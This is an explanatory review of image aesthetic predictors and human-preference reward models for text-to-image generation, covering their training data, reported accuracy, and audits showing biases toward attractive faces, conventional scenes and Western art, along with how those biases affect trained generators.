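LAION, a nonprofit, collected links to more than five billion captioned web images in a dataset called LAION-5B. To find the attractive images, LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, made a program that predicts the rating, from 1 to 10, that people would give a picture if asked how much they liked it (*LAION-Aesthetics*, Schuhmann 2022).

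It works in two steps. CLIP, the network that places images and captions in one space, turns the image into an embedding x of several hundred numbers. A linear model then calculates

score = w · x + b

where w holds one weight for each number and b is a constant. For a toy embedding of (0.6, 0.8), weights of (5, 2.5) and a constant of 1, the score is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves CLIP unchanged.

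This design takes little compute to run, but the linear model works only from the CLIP embedding, not the pixels. If CLIP gives nearly the same embedding to a hand with five fingers and a hand with six, the two pictures get nearly the same score. Because the model is linear, the effect of one feature on the score also can't depend on another feature. If some direction in the embedding corresponds to soft light, more soft light adds as much to the score of a crime-scene photograph as it does to the score of a wedding portrait.

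Schuhmann trained the first version on 5,000 ratings from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), a collection of AI-generated images, though LAION's dataset page gives 4,000 samples, rated from 0 to 10. After removing images that probably had watermarks or unsafe content, LAION kept 120 million that scored above 7 and a separate set of 8 million that scored above 8.

The second version used three training sets. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where they came from:

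| Training set | Images | Mean ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA photographs | 255,530 | 210 | Members of a photography contest site |
| SAC | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

Schuhmann's post gives only 15,000 images for LAION-Logos, a set he added so that the program could judge pictures containing text.

AVA's labels are much more precise than SAC's. Ratings of a typical AVA photograph have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so an average of 210 ratings has a standard error of about 0.1. If opinions of SAC images vary as much, a single SAC rating will typically differ from the image's true average by about 1.4 points. Chance errors partly cancel across SAC's many images, but bias from the raters' shared tastes doesn't, and 50 people supplied 87.4% of the ratings.

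AVA's voters rated photographs as entries in contests with set themes, and entries on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. Taylor and colleagues point out that if a predictor is trained on the raw averages, its scores may reflect the subject's mood rather than the picture's quality.

Schuhmann also tried more complex networks, some of which had slightly lower errors. He kept the linear model because its ranking of LAION-5B looked best to him. Checking the rankings was sensible, since a low error on contest photographs doesn't guarantee a good ranking of web images, but the final choice depended on one person's judgment.

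LAION then used the second version to cut the 2.37 billion images with English captions at several thresholds:

| Minimum score | Images kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Stable Diffusion V1 was trained on images that scored 5 or higher. A threshold of 6 would have excluded 98% of those images, so near these thresholds an error of a few tenths of a point changes whether a great many images are included. Score distributions also differ between the two versions of the predictor. The first gave about 15% of English-captioned images a score of 6 or more, while the second gave 0.5% of them a score that high.

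### What an average leaves out

Suppose 100 people rate two pictures, a pleasant sunset (A) and an experimental photograph (B):

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picture B | 10 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 10 |

Pictures A and B both have an average rating of 5.5, so a model that predicted averages perfectly would give them the same score. Yet 45 people gave B at least an 8, while nobody gave A more than a 7. The standard deviation is 0.8 for A and 3.3 for B. Asking people to choose between the two wouldn't reveal this difference either, because each picture would win about half the time.

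In *NIMA*, Talebi and Milanfar (2017) tried to keep this information by predicting the whole distribution of ratings. They took object-recognition networks and replaced the last layer of each with ten outputs, one for the share of people giving each rating. They then retrained each network in full on AVA, whereas Schuhmann left CLIP unchanged.

Their loss compares running totals. If P(k) is the share of people who gave a rating of k or lower and Q(k) is the network's prediction of that share, the distance between the two distributions is

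√( (1/10) × Σ (P(k) − Q(k))² )

Suppose everyone gives a picture a 5. If the network predicts that everyone gives it a 6, the running totals differ only at k = 5, and the distance is 0.32. If it predicts that everyone gives it a 10, the totals differ at five values of k, and the distance is 0.71. A standard classification loss ignores the order of the ratings, so it would give both predictions the same penalty.

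On photographs kept out of training, the average scores predicted by the best version of NIMA correlated with the real averages at 0.636. Its predicted standard deviations correlated with the real ones at only 0.233, so they accounted for about 5% of the variation in how much people disagreed. NIMA therefore outputs a full distribution, but its predictions barely distinguish a picture like A from one like B.

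### Where the choices come from

Developers of preference models have collected choices in different ways. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app for people who already wanted to generate images. A user wrote a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. The app gave users no criteria for choosing, and they knew what they had hoped to see. The researchers trained PickScore on these choices.

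To build the model in *ImageReward* (2023), Xu, Liu and colleagues took prompts and images from DiffusionDB, a public collection of work by Stable Diffusion users. Trained annotators rated each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the four to nine images for each prompt. The annotators' instructions explained how to settle conflicts between these criteria.

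Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) built *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2) from people's rankings of images. They found that 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB named one fantasy artist, Greg Rutkowski, and that many were contradictory, for example asking for both a Renaissance oil painting and hyperrealism. They had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences and added captions of ordinary photographs. Fifty contractors without art training ranked the images, and seven others checked their work.

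The Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS) scores different reasons for liking an image separately. For *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three annotators rate both images in each pair from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail, match to the prompt and overall quality. The instructions put composition, colour and atmosphere under aesthetics, and distorted hands under detail. A developer can therefore use MPS to score aesthetics alone, which the other models don't allow.

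*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) added real photographs, images from newer generators, and choices by users of the image generator Midjourney. Its annotators chose the image they preferred after considering detail, artistry and aesthetics as well as the prompt.

| Model | Comparisons collected | Who made the choices | Network it builds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 136,892 | Trained annotators | BLIP |
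| PickScore | 583,747 | App users | CLIP |
| HPSv2 | 798,090 | Contractors | CLIP |
| MPS | 918,315 | Crowd workers | CLIP |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million | Screened annotators and Midjourney users | Qwen2-VL |

BLIP, like CLIP, links images with text, while Qwen2-VL is a language model that accepts images. Counts of rankings and comparisons aren't equivalent, because ranking four images yields six comparisons. For example, HPSv2's 645,090 training comparisons come from 107,515 rankings, each by one person.

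### The loss and the reported accuracy

All five models are trained with a form of the Bradley–Terry loss described in the first section. Some papers describe the loss as a distance between predicted and actual choices, but Ma and colleagues show that this reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula when one image is preferred. PickScore also learns from ties, for which the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

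HPSv3 replaces each score with a bell curve whose width represents the network's uncertainty. An image that scores 2 points higher than another normally has a predicted 88% chance of being preferred. If the gap has a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance falls to about 78%, which makes the loss smaller if the label is wrong. The change raised accuracy only a little, from 76.3% to 76.9% on the HPSv3 test set and from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic.

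The table gives Ma and colleagues' figures for how often each scorer picked the image people preferred. Each column is a test set from the project named in its heading.

| Scorer | HPSv3 | HPSv2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 59.9% | 76.8% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 79.8% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.3% | 83.3% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
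| MPS | 64.3% | 83.5% | 63.1% | 67.5% |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 85.4% | 72.8% | 66.8% |

Accuracy varies more between test sets than between most of the scorers. On the HPSv2 set, the LAION predictor beat ImageReward without seeing the prompts. That set pairs strong generators with weak ones, and a scorer can do well on such pairs by recognising the better generator. People agreed on 93% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the older GLIDE, but on only 62% between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2. On the ImageReward set, where two annotators agreed only about 65% of the time, no scorer got above 68%.

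HPSv3 leads on three of the four sets, but its training data included pairs from all four projects. When Ma and colleagues trained the same network only on HPSv2's data, its accuracy on the HPSv3 set was 66.6%, about the same as PickScore's. So most of HPSv3's 11-point lead over PickScore on that set depends on its training data.

Kirstain and colleagues describe PickScore's score of 70.5% as superhuman because human "experts" scored 68.0% on the same test. These experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they didn't know what the user had wanted. Random guessing scored 56.8%, since a tie earned half a point, and the LAION predictor did no better. With only 500 test examples, PickScore's score has a standard error of about 2 points, so its lead over the experts could be due to chance.

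Ranking whole generators is easier than judging single pairs of images. In a comparison by Ma and colleagues, the rank correlation with people's ranking of generators was 0.76 for the LAION predictor, 0.77 for ImageReward and 0.94 for HPSv3.

### How HPSv3 chose its raters and pairs

Ma and colleagues screened their annotators against professional artists. Twenty artists judged 600 pairs and agreed on about 80% of them. Each candidate then saw 20 of these pairs and had to match the artists on at least 16.

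This test keeps out people who guess, since they would pass only 0.6% of the time. It also keeps out careful people whose taste differs from the artists', since even someone who agreed with the artists on 80% of all pairs would fail 37% of the time. Of the annotators, 88.95% were aged 18 to 40, which Ma and colleagues present as an advantage because people that age know current fashions.

Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, and only pairs with a confidence above 95% entered the training set. In one published example, 8 of 9 annotators agreed (89%) and the confidence was 98%, so confidence isn't simply the share of annotators who agreed. The paper describes its methods inconsistently. Elsewhere it gives an agreement threshold of 90%, and in its limitations section it reports that the researchers didn't collect annotators' ages.

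The filter removes careless labels, but also pairs that people have good reasons to disagree about. It would have excluded the pair of the sunset and the experimental photograph. HPSv3 therefore learns mainly from pairs on which a fairly young group, selected for agreement with artists, was nearly unanimous. Its training data contains little direct evidence about pictures that some people love and others dislike.

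Ma and colleagues also used an aesthetic predictor to select about 58,000 real photographs, from roughly 5 million, to mark the top of the quality range. They trained a new predictor for this on 20,000 images because they found that LAION's strongly favoured oil paintings.

### Multimodal language models as scorers

HPSv3, for example, attaches a small network to a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text. The network turns the model's internal features into a score, and HPSv3 trains both on human choices. Using a larger model seems to help. The version with 2 billion parameters scored 66.3% on the HPSv3 set, not far above a CLIP version's 63.5%, while the version with 7 billion scored 76.9%.

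*VisionReward* (2024) has a multimodal model answer yes-or-no questions about an image. The score is a weighted sum of the answers, with weights learned from people's preferences. In a made-up example with only two questions, where good lighting is worth 0.6 and natural-looking hands are worth 1.0, a well-lit portrait with a mangled hand would score 0.6, and a developer could see that the hand lowered the score. But the sum treats each answer separately, so harsh lighting lowers the score by the same amount in a horror poster as in a passport photograph.

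Researchers can also prompt a general-purpose model for a judgement. This needs no new training, but its judgements depend on whatever the model learned before. CREward used this method to get its training labels.

These methods haven't displaced the older scorers. Taylor and colleagues report that researchers often use the LAION predictor to grade generated images, and that LAION had released no successor to it by January 2026. The 2026 training experiments described in the first section also used the LAION predictor, PickScore and HPS.

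### Predicting one person's taste

All these scorers give a picture the same score for every viewer. A personalised predictor also learns from one viewer's earlier ratings or choices, which are probably a better guide than the demographic profiles that AesBiasBench gave to models. How much this can improve accuracy depends on how much people disagree about the picture. For the experimental photograph, the best single prediction for everyone is 5.5, which typically misses an individual's rating by 3.3 points. Given which half of the audience a viewer belongs to, the best prediction would be 2.3 or 8.7, and the typical error would fall to 0.9. For the sunset, the single prediction is already within about 0.8 points, so personalising it would help little.

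PickScore's data records which user made each choice, so it allows a direct test of the gain from personalization. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a personal reward to each of the 631 users with the most comparisons and tests it on 50 of that user's choices held out of training. With only 50 choices, the standard error for one user is about 7 points, too large to judge that user's result. Across all 631 users it falls to about 0.3 points, small enough to detect a slight average gain.

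The study also checks its method on artificial viewers whose preferences follow known weights, with 100 choices for fitting and another 100 for testing. Real users are harder to model, because their tastes may not fit any set of weights and may change from one prompt to the next. The 631 users are the most active, so the test can't show how well a personal reward would work for someone who has made only five choices.

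## What audits of image scorers found

An accuracy test counts how often an image scorer agrees with people, so it can't detect a bias that the scorer and its raters share. In an audit, researchers look for such biases directly by giving the scorer chosen pictures and checking the scores for patterns. Some researchers compare the scores of different kinds of existing pictures, which shows what the scorer favours in practice. Others edit one feature of a picture and measure how the score changes, which gives better evidence about the cause.

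### Captions above and below 6.5

Taylor and colleagues began their audit of the LAION predictor with the 1.2 billion captioned images that it had scored at 4.5 or higher. About 625,000 of these reached 6.5, a threshold that researchers often use to select high-quality images. To find out which words were more common above the threshold, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log (share of images with the word that reach 6.5 / share of all images that reach 6.5)

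PMI is 0 if images with the word in their captions pass the threshold as often as other images, positive if they pass more often, and negative if they pass less often. About one image in 1,900 reaches 6.5, so if a word appears in a million captions, about 520 of those images would pass by chance. With base-2 logarithms, the PMI is 1 if 1,040 pass and −1 if 260 do.

Of the identity terms in the audit, "woman" and "women" had the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with scores above the threshold. Images whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people scored above the threshold less often than chance would predict. Terms for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians had higher PMI than terms for Jews and Muslims.

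PMI doesn't show how many images are involved. The terms for white and Latino people both had a PMI of −0.95, but the first appeared in 9,617 captions above the threshold and the second in 26. "Woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706, "gay" in 102 and "non-binary" in none.

Captions are also an unreliable guide to what a picture shows. Taylor and colleagues point out that people often leave whiteness unmentioned, so a low PMI for "Caucasian" or "European" doesn't establish that the predictor gives lower scores to pictures of Europeans. The word "white" also describes dresses and walls, so many of the 9,617 captions may not refer to a person's race.

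The result for women could partly reflect where the pictures came from. The 25 most common websites supplied 52% of the images above the threshold, compared with 36% of the full set. Several of them, such as DeviantArt and 500px, are sites where artists and photographers show their work. If photographers there often use "woman" in the captions of carefully lit portraits, the predictor may score those portraits highly because of the lighting. A filter would still let through more pictures of women, but retraining the predictor on more pictures of men might not change that.

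### Museum objects and paintings

Taylor and colleagues then scored 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 (0.07%) scored 6.5 or higher. The table shows ten of the museum's 19 departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
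| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

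Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor favours Western and Japanese art, and they call this an "imperial gaze". They also note a confound, because the predictor seems to give flat pictures higher scores and some departments hold mostly objects, which the museum has photographed for its records. The table suggests that this confound is large. European Sculpture and Decorative Arts had almost the same median score as the department for Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania, so European origin did little to raise the scores of photographed objects. The 177 top images included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Hokusai and Hiroshige, two printmakers known for landscapes, made 55 of the 177. A better test of cultural bias would compare only flat works, such as Islamic manuscript paintings and European watercolours.

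A filter removes low-scoring images whether culture or format caused the low scores. LAION's threshold of 5, used to select the training images for Stable Diffusion V1, would remove more than half the images in 15 of the 19 departments.

The third set avoids most of the problem with objects. WikiArt contains 81,444 works, mainly by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s.

| Genre or style | Works | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
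|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 5.97 | 539 |
| Portrait | 14,112 | 5.90 | 693 |
| Landscape | 13,358 | 5.87 | 505 |
| Nude painting | 1,923 | 5.45 | 3 |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 646 |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 634 |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 12 |
| Abstract Expressionism | 2,782 | 4.96 | 0 |

None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or higher. Only one of Picasso's 762 works scored above 6.5, and none by Warhol or Dalí did. By contrast, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard scored above 6.5. Both painted Paris streets, and their works account for much of the success of cityscapes. If WikiArt labels all their works as cityscapes, the pass rate for the remaining cityscapes is about 4%, the same as for landscapes.

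Taylor and colleagues suggest describing the predictor as a measure of photorealism. That fits the low scores for abstraction, but Impressionist paintings scored as high as Realist ones, and Hokusai's prints look nothing like photographs. A preference for recognisable, conventionally pleasant scenes fits the results better. The researchers also describe a "male gaze", based on the captions about women and the founder's part in designing the predictor, but the low scores for nude paintings don't fit this well.

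### Pictures that are unattractive on purpose

Unlike the LAION predictor, preference models take the prompt as input, so they could in principle detect when an artist wants a picture to look harsh. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, tested whether the models take such requests into account. The *Position* paper mentioned in the first section reports the same research.

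The test works in four steps:

1. A language model rewrites 300 ordinary image captions to ask for effects that people usually dislike, such as blur, dull lighting or clashing colours. It takes these from the descriptions of bad pictures in VisionReward's guidelines for annotators.
2. Ten image generators each draw one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt.
3. A large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, decides which of the two pictures fits the rewritten prompt better. The researchers drop ties.
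4. Each scorer receives the rewritten prompt with both pictures. It is right if it gives the better-fitting picture the higher score.

Eighteen people checked a sample of 40 items, and Qwen's choices matched theirs 92% of the time once the researchers had removed ties.

| Scorer | Builds on | Chose the better-fitting picture |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | – | 97% |
| CLIP | – | 91% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 85% |
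| ImageReward | BLIP | 76% |
| MPS | CLIP | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | CLIP | 57% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 38% |

CLIP and BLIP, which weren't trained on people's preferences between images, did best. The prompts therefore weren't too complicated for networks of this kind, and learning people's preferences seems to have made the scorers worse at following the prompts. HPSv3, the most accurate scorer on three of the four preference tests in the previous section, did worse than chance here.

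The paper's other statistics imply that the picture from the rewritten prompt was the right answer in roughly 90% or more of the pairs, so a program that always chose the uglier picture would have scored about as well as CLIP. The table mainly shows how often each scorer chose an unattractive picture when the prompt specified one, and HPSv3 usually didn't.

One likely reason is that people labeling ordinary preference data rarely have to choose between a prettier image and one that follows the prompt better. If both images show the requested dog and people choose the prettier one, a network can predict most choices without learning how to score images when the prompt asks for an ugly dog.

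In a second test, Guo and colleagues generated pictures of happy people, edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, and gave the scorers a prompt describing the negative emotion. HPSv3 chose the matching picture in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, while BLIP chose it in 96%, 79% and 95%. But the matching picture was always the edited one. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of four scorers including PickScore and HPSv2, reports that they penalise any change to a picture's original pixels. Some of HPSv3's apparent bias against anger could therefore be a penalty for editing. Editing originally angry faces to look happy would separate the two effects.

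### Low scores for famous paintings

Guo and colleagues also scored real art, using factual captions written by a language model. HPSv3 gave Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, even with a prompt that named its style, Fauvism, which uses deliberately unnatural colours. Images that the generator Nano Banana made from ordinary prompts averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of 2.98, so the painting was 3.5 standard deviations below their average. On some scorers, about 10,000 artworks from a research collection scored lower than images by early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

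One objection is that most of these scorers were trained on AI-generated images and may simply handle paintings badly. Guo and colleagues reply that current generators can imitate such styles, that failing to recognise important art is itself a bias, and that a low score, whatever its cause, makes a generator less likely to produce the style.

The third reply depends on how a developer uses the score. Preference models learn only to compare pictures made for the same prompt, so a 5 on one prompt needn't mean the same as a 5 on another. A filter with a fixed threshold applies the same cutoff to every prompt anyway, and would throw out the Matisse. GRPO, the training method in the snowman experiment, compares each picture only with others made for the same prompt. If every Fauvist picture in a group lost the same number of points, the penalty would cancel out, and the harm would come from the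 scorer ranking the least Fauvist picture highest. The test with paired pictures measures that kind of ranking, so it is stronger evidence than the scores of famous paintings.

A developer could also defend a pleasing default, since most people who ask for a dog in a park want a sharp, well-lit picture and would be annoyed to get something else. Guo and colleagues accept that an average preference exists, but object to applying it to someone who has asked for something different. They compare this to a sorting machine that discards sour pineapples even when the customer ordered one. They also argue that ugliness has uses, for example in anti-war art, and that a generator which makes every scene cheerful misrepresents the world. The case for a pleasing default is strong when the prompt leaves the style open, but it doesn't justify scoring the prettier picture higher when the user has explicitly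 asked for blur.

### Attractive faces and human raters

The bias with faces may begin with the people who supply the training data. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, analysed responses from 47 people who each ranked 20 sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, everyone rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

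The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, so differences between real and generated pictures couldn't affect it. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher under both the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.0006) and the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018). The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028), so asking about fidelity seems to reduce the bias without removing it. More trustworthy faces also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity made no significant difference.

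The order of the tasks is a weakness, as Mannering and colleagues acknowledge. People rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have raised a face's rating to match its rank. Collecting the attractiveness ratings from a separate group would solve this.

The researchers then estimated how much the bias could affect a leaderboard. Sites such as LMArena (Chatbot Arena's newer name) turn users' choices between two pictures into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of d points predicts a win rate of

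1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Mannering and colleagues rated real and generated faces as two competitors, replaying the participants' choices in 10,000 random orders. When the researchers selected less attractive real faces and more attractive generated ones, the generated faces led by about 124 rating points, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. With more attractive real faces and less attractive generated ones, the real faces led by only about 12 points, or 52%.

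The two leads aren't directly comparable because the average gap in attractiveness was 34 points in the first case and 10 in the second. If each point of attractiveness added the same amount, and being generated also had a constant effect, generated faces would be about 19 Elo points ahead at equal attractiveness. Participants may therefore have found the generated faces slightly better, although the researchers assumed that real photographs were of higher quality. They supported this assumption with a detector that rated the generated faces as more likely to be fake in 87 of the 100 sets, but a detector can identify a face as artificial even if people see nothing wrong with it.

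The paper gives each Elo rating a standard error of 0.6, but that reflects only the random order of the comparisons. Another 47 people could produce a noticeably different lead. Mannering and colleagues describe the simulation as evidence of a possible weakness, not as a measurement of any existing leaderboard. Users of a real leaderboard also ask for landscapes, logos and food, so an advantage in drawing pretty faces would count for less there.

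### Attractive faces and the scorers

Mannering and colleagues tested the scorers on edited versions of 100 celebrity photographs. Each edit changed one of 40 features, such as hair colour, age or attractiveness. They made each change at four random strengths in either direction, which produced 16,000 images, all captioned "a photo of a face". The table shows how strongly each scorer's output correlated with the strength of the attractiveness edit.

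| Scorer | Correlation with attractiveness | Feature with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractiveness |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractiveness |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractiveness |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractiveness, level with a pointed nose |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION predictor | Not in its top five | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | Not in its top five | Heavy make-up (−0.33) |

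A general penalty for edited images can't explain these figures, because it would lower the scores for edits in both directions and the correlation would be near zero. But the attractiveness edit may change several things at once. The editing program learned attractiveness from labelled photographs of celebrities, and the faces that people label as attractive may also be younger or better lit. The same scorers often gave higher scores to younger faces and oval faces, and lower scores to heavier ones.

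HPSv3 also tended to give higher scores to attractive faces in real, unedited photographs. It was the only one of the five preference models trained partly on real photographs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with people's beauty ratings on one set of faces and with a yes-or-no attractiveness label on another, which is about 12% of the variance in each case. The researchers also predicted HPSv3's scores from all 40 features at once, gradually raising a penalty that removes the weakest predictors. Attractiveness remained longest, until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next feature, wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25.

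More detailed captions usually weakened the correlation with attractiveness, and for ImageReward they removed it. ImageReward's annotators were told to judge fidelity and the match to the prompt, and the model's low correlation is consistent with the effect of wording found in the study of human raters. But ImageReward also differs from the other scorers in its network and training images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

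Mannering and colleagues use CLIP and the LAION predictor as controls not trained on human preferences. That is only partly true of the LAION predictor, which learned from people's ratings of how much they liked images. Training on such ratings therefore doesn't always produce a strong bias towards attractive faces. Many of the ratings came from photography contests, where voters may have paid more attention to the photographer's skill than to the sitter's looks.

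The LAION predictor's scores had their strongest positive correlations with blond hair, a pointed nose, earrings and arched eyebrows, and their strongest negative one with a moustache. The researchers see no pattern in the features the predictor favours, but most of these features distinguish women from men in celebrity photographs, which fits Taylor and colleagues' finding about captions. The predictor may favour pictures of women without particularly favouring attractive ones.

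The evidence on race is less consistent. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that HPS and ImageReward generally gave their highest scores to images of White people. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* gradually changed features such as skin tone within a single picture and attributed the lower scores to the editing itself. Both results could be right, because pictures of people from different groups can also differ in clothing, lighting and background, which an edit holds constant. But a strong penalty for editing could hide a weaker preference based on skin tone.

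A scorer can have one of these biases without much of another, so developers have to check for each one. PickScore had the second-strongest correlation with attractiveness, but it did better than any other preference model in Guo and colleagues' table when a prompt asked for an unattractive picture.

### Correcting a score for attractiveness

Once an audit has measured a bias, a developer can try to subtract it. Mannering and colleagues trained a program to predict how attractive a face is and adjusted each score S as follows:

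adjusted score = S + β₀A + β₁

Here A is the predicted attractiveness, and β₀ and β₁ are constants. If β₀ were −2, a face with a predicted attractiveness of 0.9 would lose 1.8 points and one with 0.2 would lose 0.4, before adding β₁. The program chooses the constants to jointly minimise the squared change in the scores and the mutual information between A and the adjusted score. Mutual information is zero when knowing one value reveals nothing about the other.

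The researchers fitted the constants on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested them on another 9,000 from each. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, the correlation between HPSv3's scores and predicted attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four scorers and five generators, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before falling to between −0.01 and 0.11.

The original correlations were much lower than in the editing test. These pictures varied in many other ways, and their captions described the person, so attractiveness explained less of the variation in scores.

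The method has two weaknesses. If a generator draws attractive faces with fewer faults, the adjustment also removes some of the credit they deserve for quality. The adjustment also depends on the attractiveness predictor, which matched the labels of 81% of celebrity photographs in a test and reflects its raters' idea of beauty. None of the test prompts mentioned attractiveness, so the results don't show how the adjustment would affect scores when a prompt asks for an unattractive face. Changing the annotators' instructions would address the bias earlier, and Mannering and colleagues consider their finding about wording more durable than the correction.

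### From a scorer's bias to a generator's

An audit shows which of two existing pictures a scorer prefers. Whether training a generator on that scorer moves its pictures in the same direction also depends on the training method, the other parts of the reward and the pictures the generator can already make. Guo and colleagues tested scorers on pictures from differently trained generators, which gives some evidence on this. The table shows how often each generator's picture from the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt better than its picture from the original caption did. Ties count as failures.

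| Generator | Starting point | Further training aimed at | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | – | – | 56% |
| DanceFlux | Flux Dev | HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores | 36% |
| PrefFlux | Flux Dev | Following prompts | 60% |
| SDXL | – | – | 72% |
| Playground 2.5 | SDXL family | General aesthetic appeal | 58% |
| SD3.5 Medium | – | – | 71% |
| SD3.5 Medium, PickScore version | SD3.5 Medium | PickScore | 69% |
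| SD3.5 Medium, GenEval version | SD3.5 Medium | Following prompts | 72% |

DanceFlux did worst, although half of its reward came from a CLIP score and CLIP was good at recognising the requested effects. When Guo and colleagues gave DanceFlux an unattractive picture to start from, along with that picture's prompt, it still made the picture more conventional. For an anti-war prompt, it produced a clean, even warm image, which HPSv3 scored highest of the five generators' attempts.

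The success rate of the SD3.5 Medium version trained on PickScore fell by only two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This matches the audit, in which PickScore was much more likely than HPSv2.1 to accept an unattractive picture. But the two cases differ in their starting models and training methods, so the comparison doesn't establish that the scorer made the difference. The PickScore version's pictures still became more conventional by HPSv3's measure.

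Results for another generator, Flux Krea, suggest that training on preferences doesn't always stop a generator from following requests for unattractive pictures. Its developers trained it towards their own taste and tried to avoid a typical AI look, and it followed such requests 78% of the time. Starting from a less processed version of Flux may also have helped. Google's Nano Banana reached 99%, so a generator can produce attractive pictures by default and still follow a request for something else.

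Mannering and colleagues tested the effect on faces with ReNO, a method that leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise from which it starts a picture. They asked for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the noise for 20 steps to raise the HPSv2.1 score. Average predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 with the generator PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 with SDXL-Turbo. HPSv2.1 received the prompt with each image, yet its score rose as the faces moved further from what the prompt asked for. Faces also became more attractive as training continued in two separate experiments that changed the generator's weights.

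These experiments used generators whose training the researchers controlled or could look up. For many commercial generators, outsiders can't trace a fault in the pictures to a particular scorer. Stability AI disclosed that early versions of Stable Diffusion used LAION's data, but its 2024 model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions only synthetic data and filtered public data. Mannering and colleagues checked the 18 models on LMArena's ranking of open image generators in August 2026 and found that ten had some training on human preferences and three had none. The documentation for the other five was unclear.

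## Training experiments with scores for writing

A judge that agrees with people about existing stories may still be a poor training reward, because training can produce texts unlike any the judge was tested on. To find out what a model learns from a score, researchers have to train a model on it and then assess the results another way.

### A stronger judge as the standard

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a strong open language model, gpt-oss-120b, instead of people to score about 164,000 answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict these scores and serve as judges. Some judges gave only a score, while others, the reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first. Most of the reasoning judges had learned to do this by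 imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

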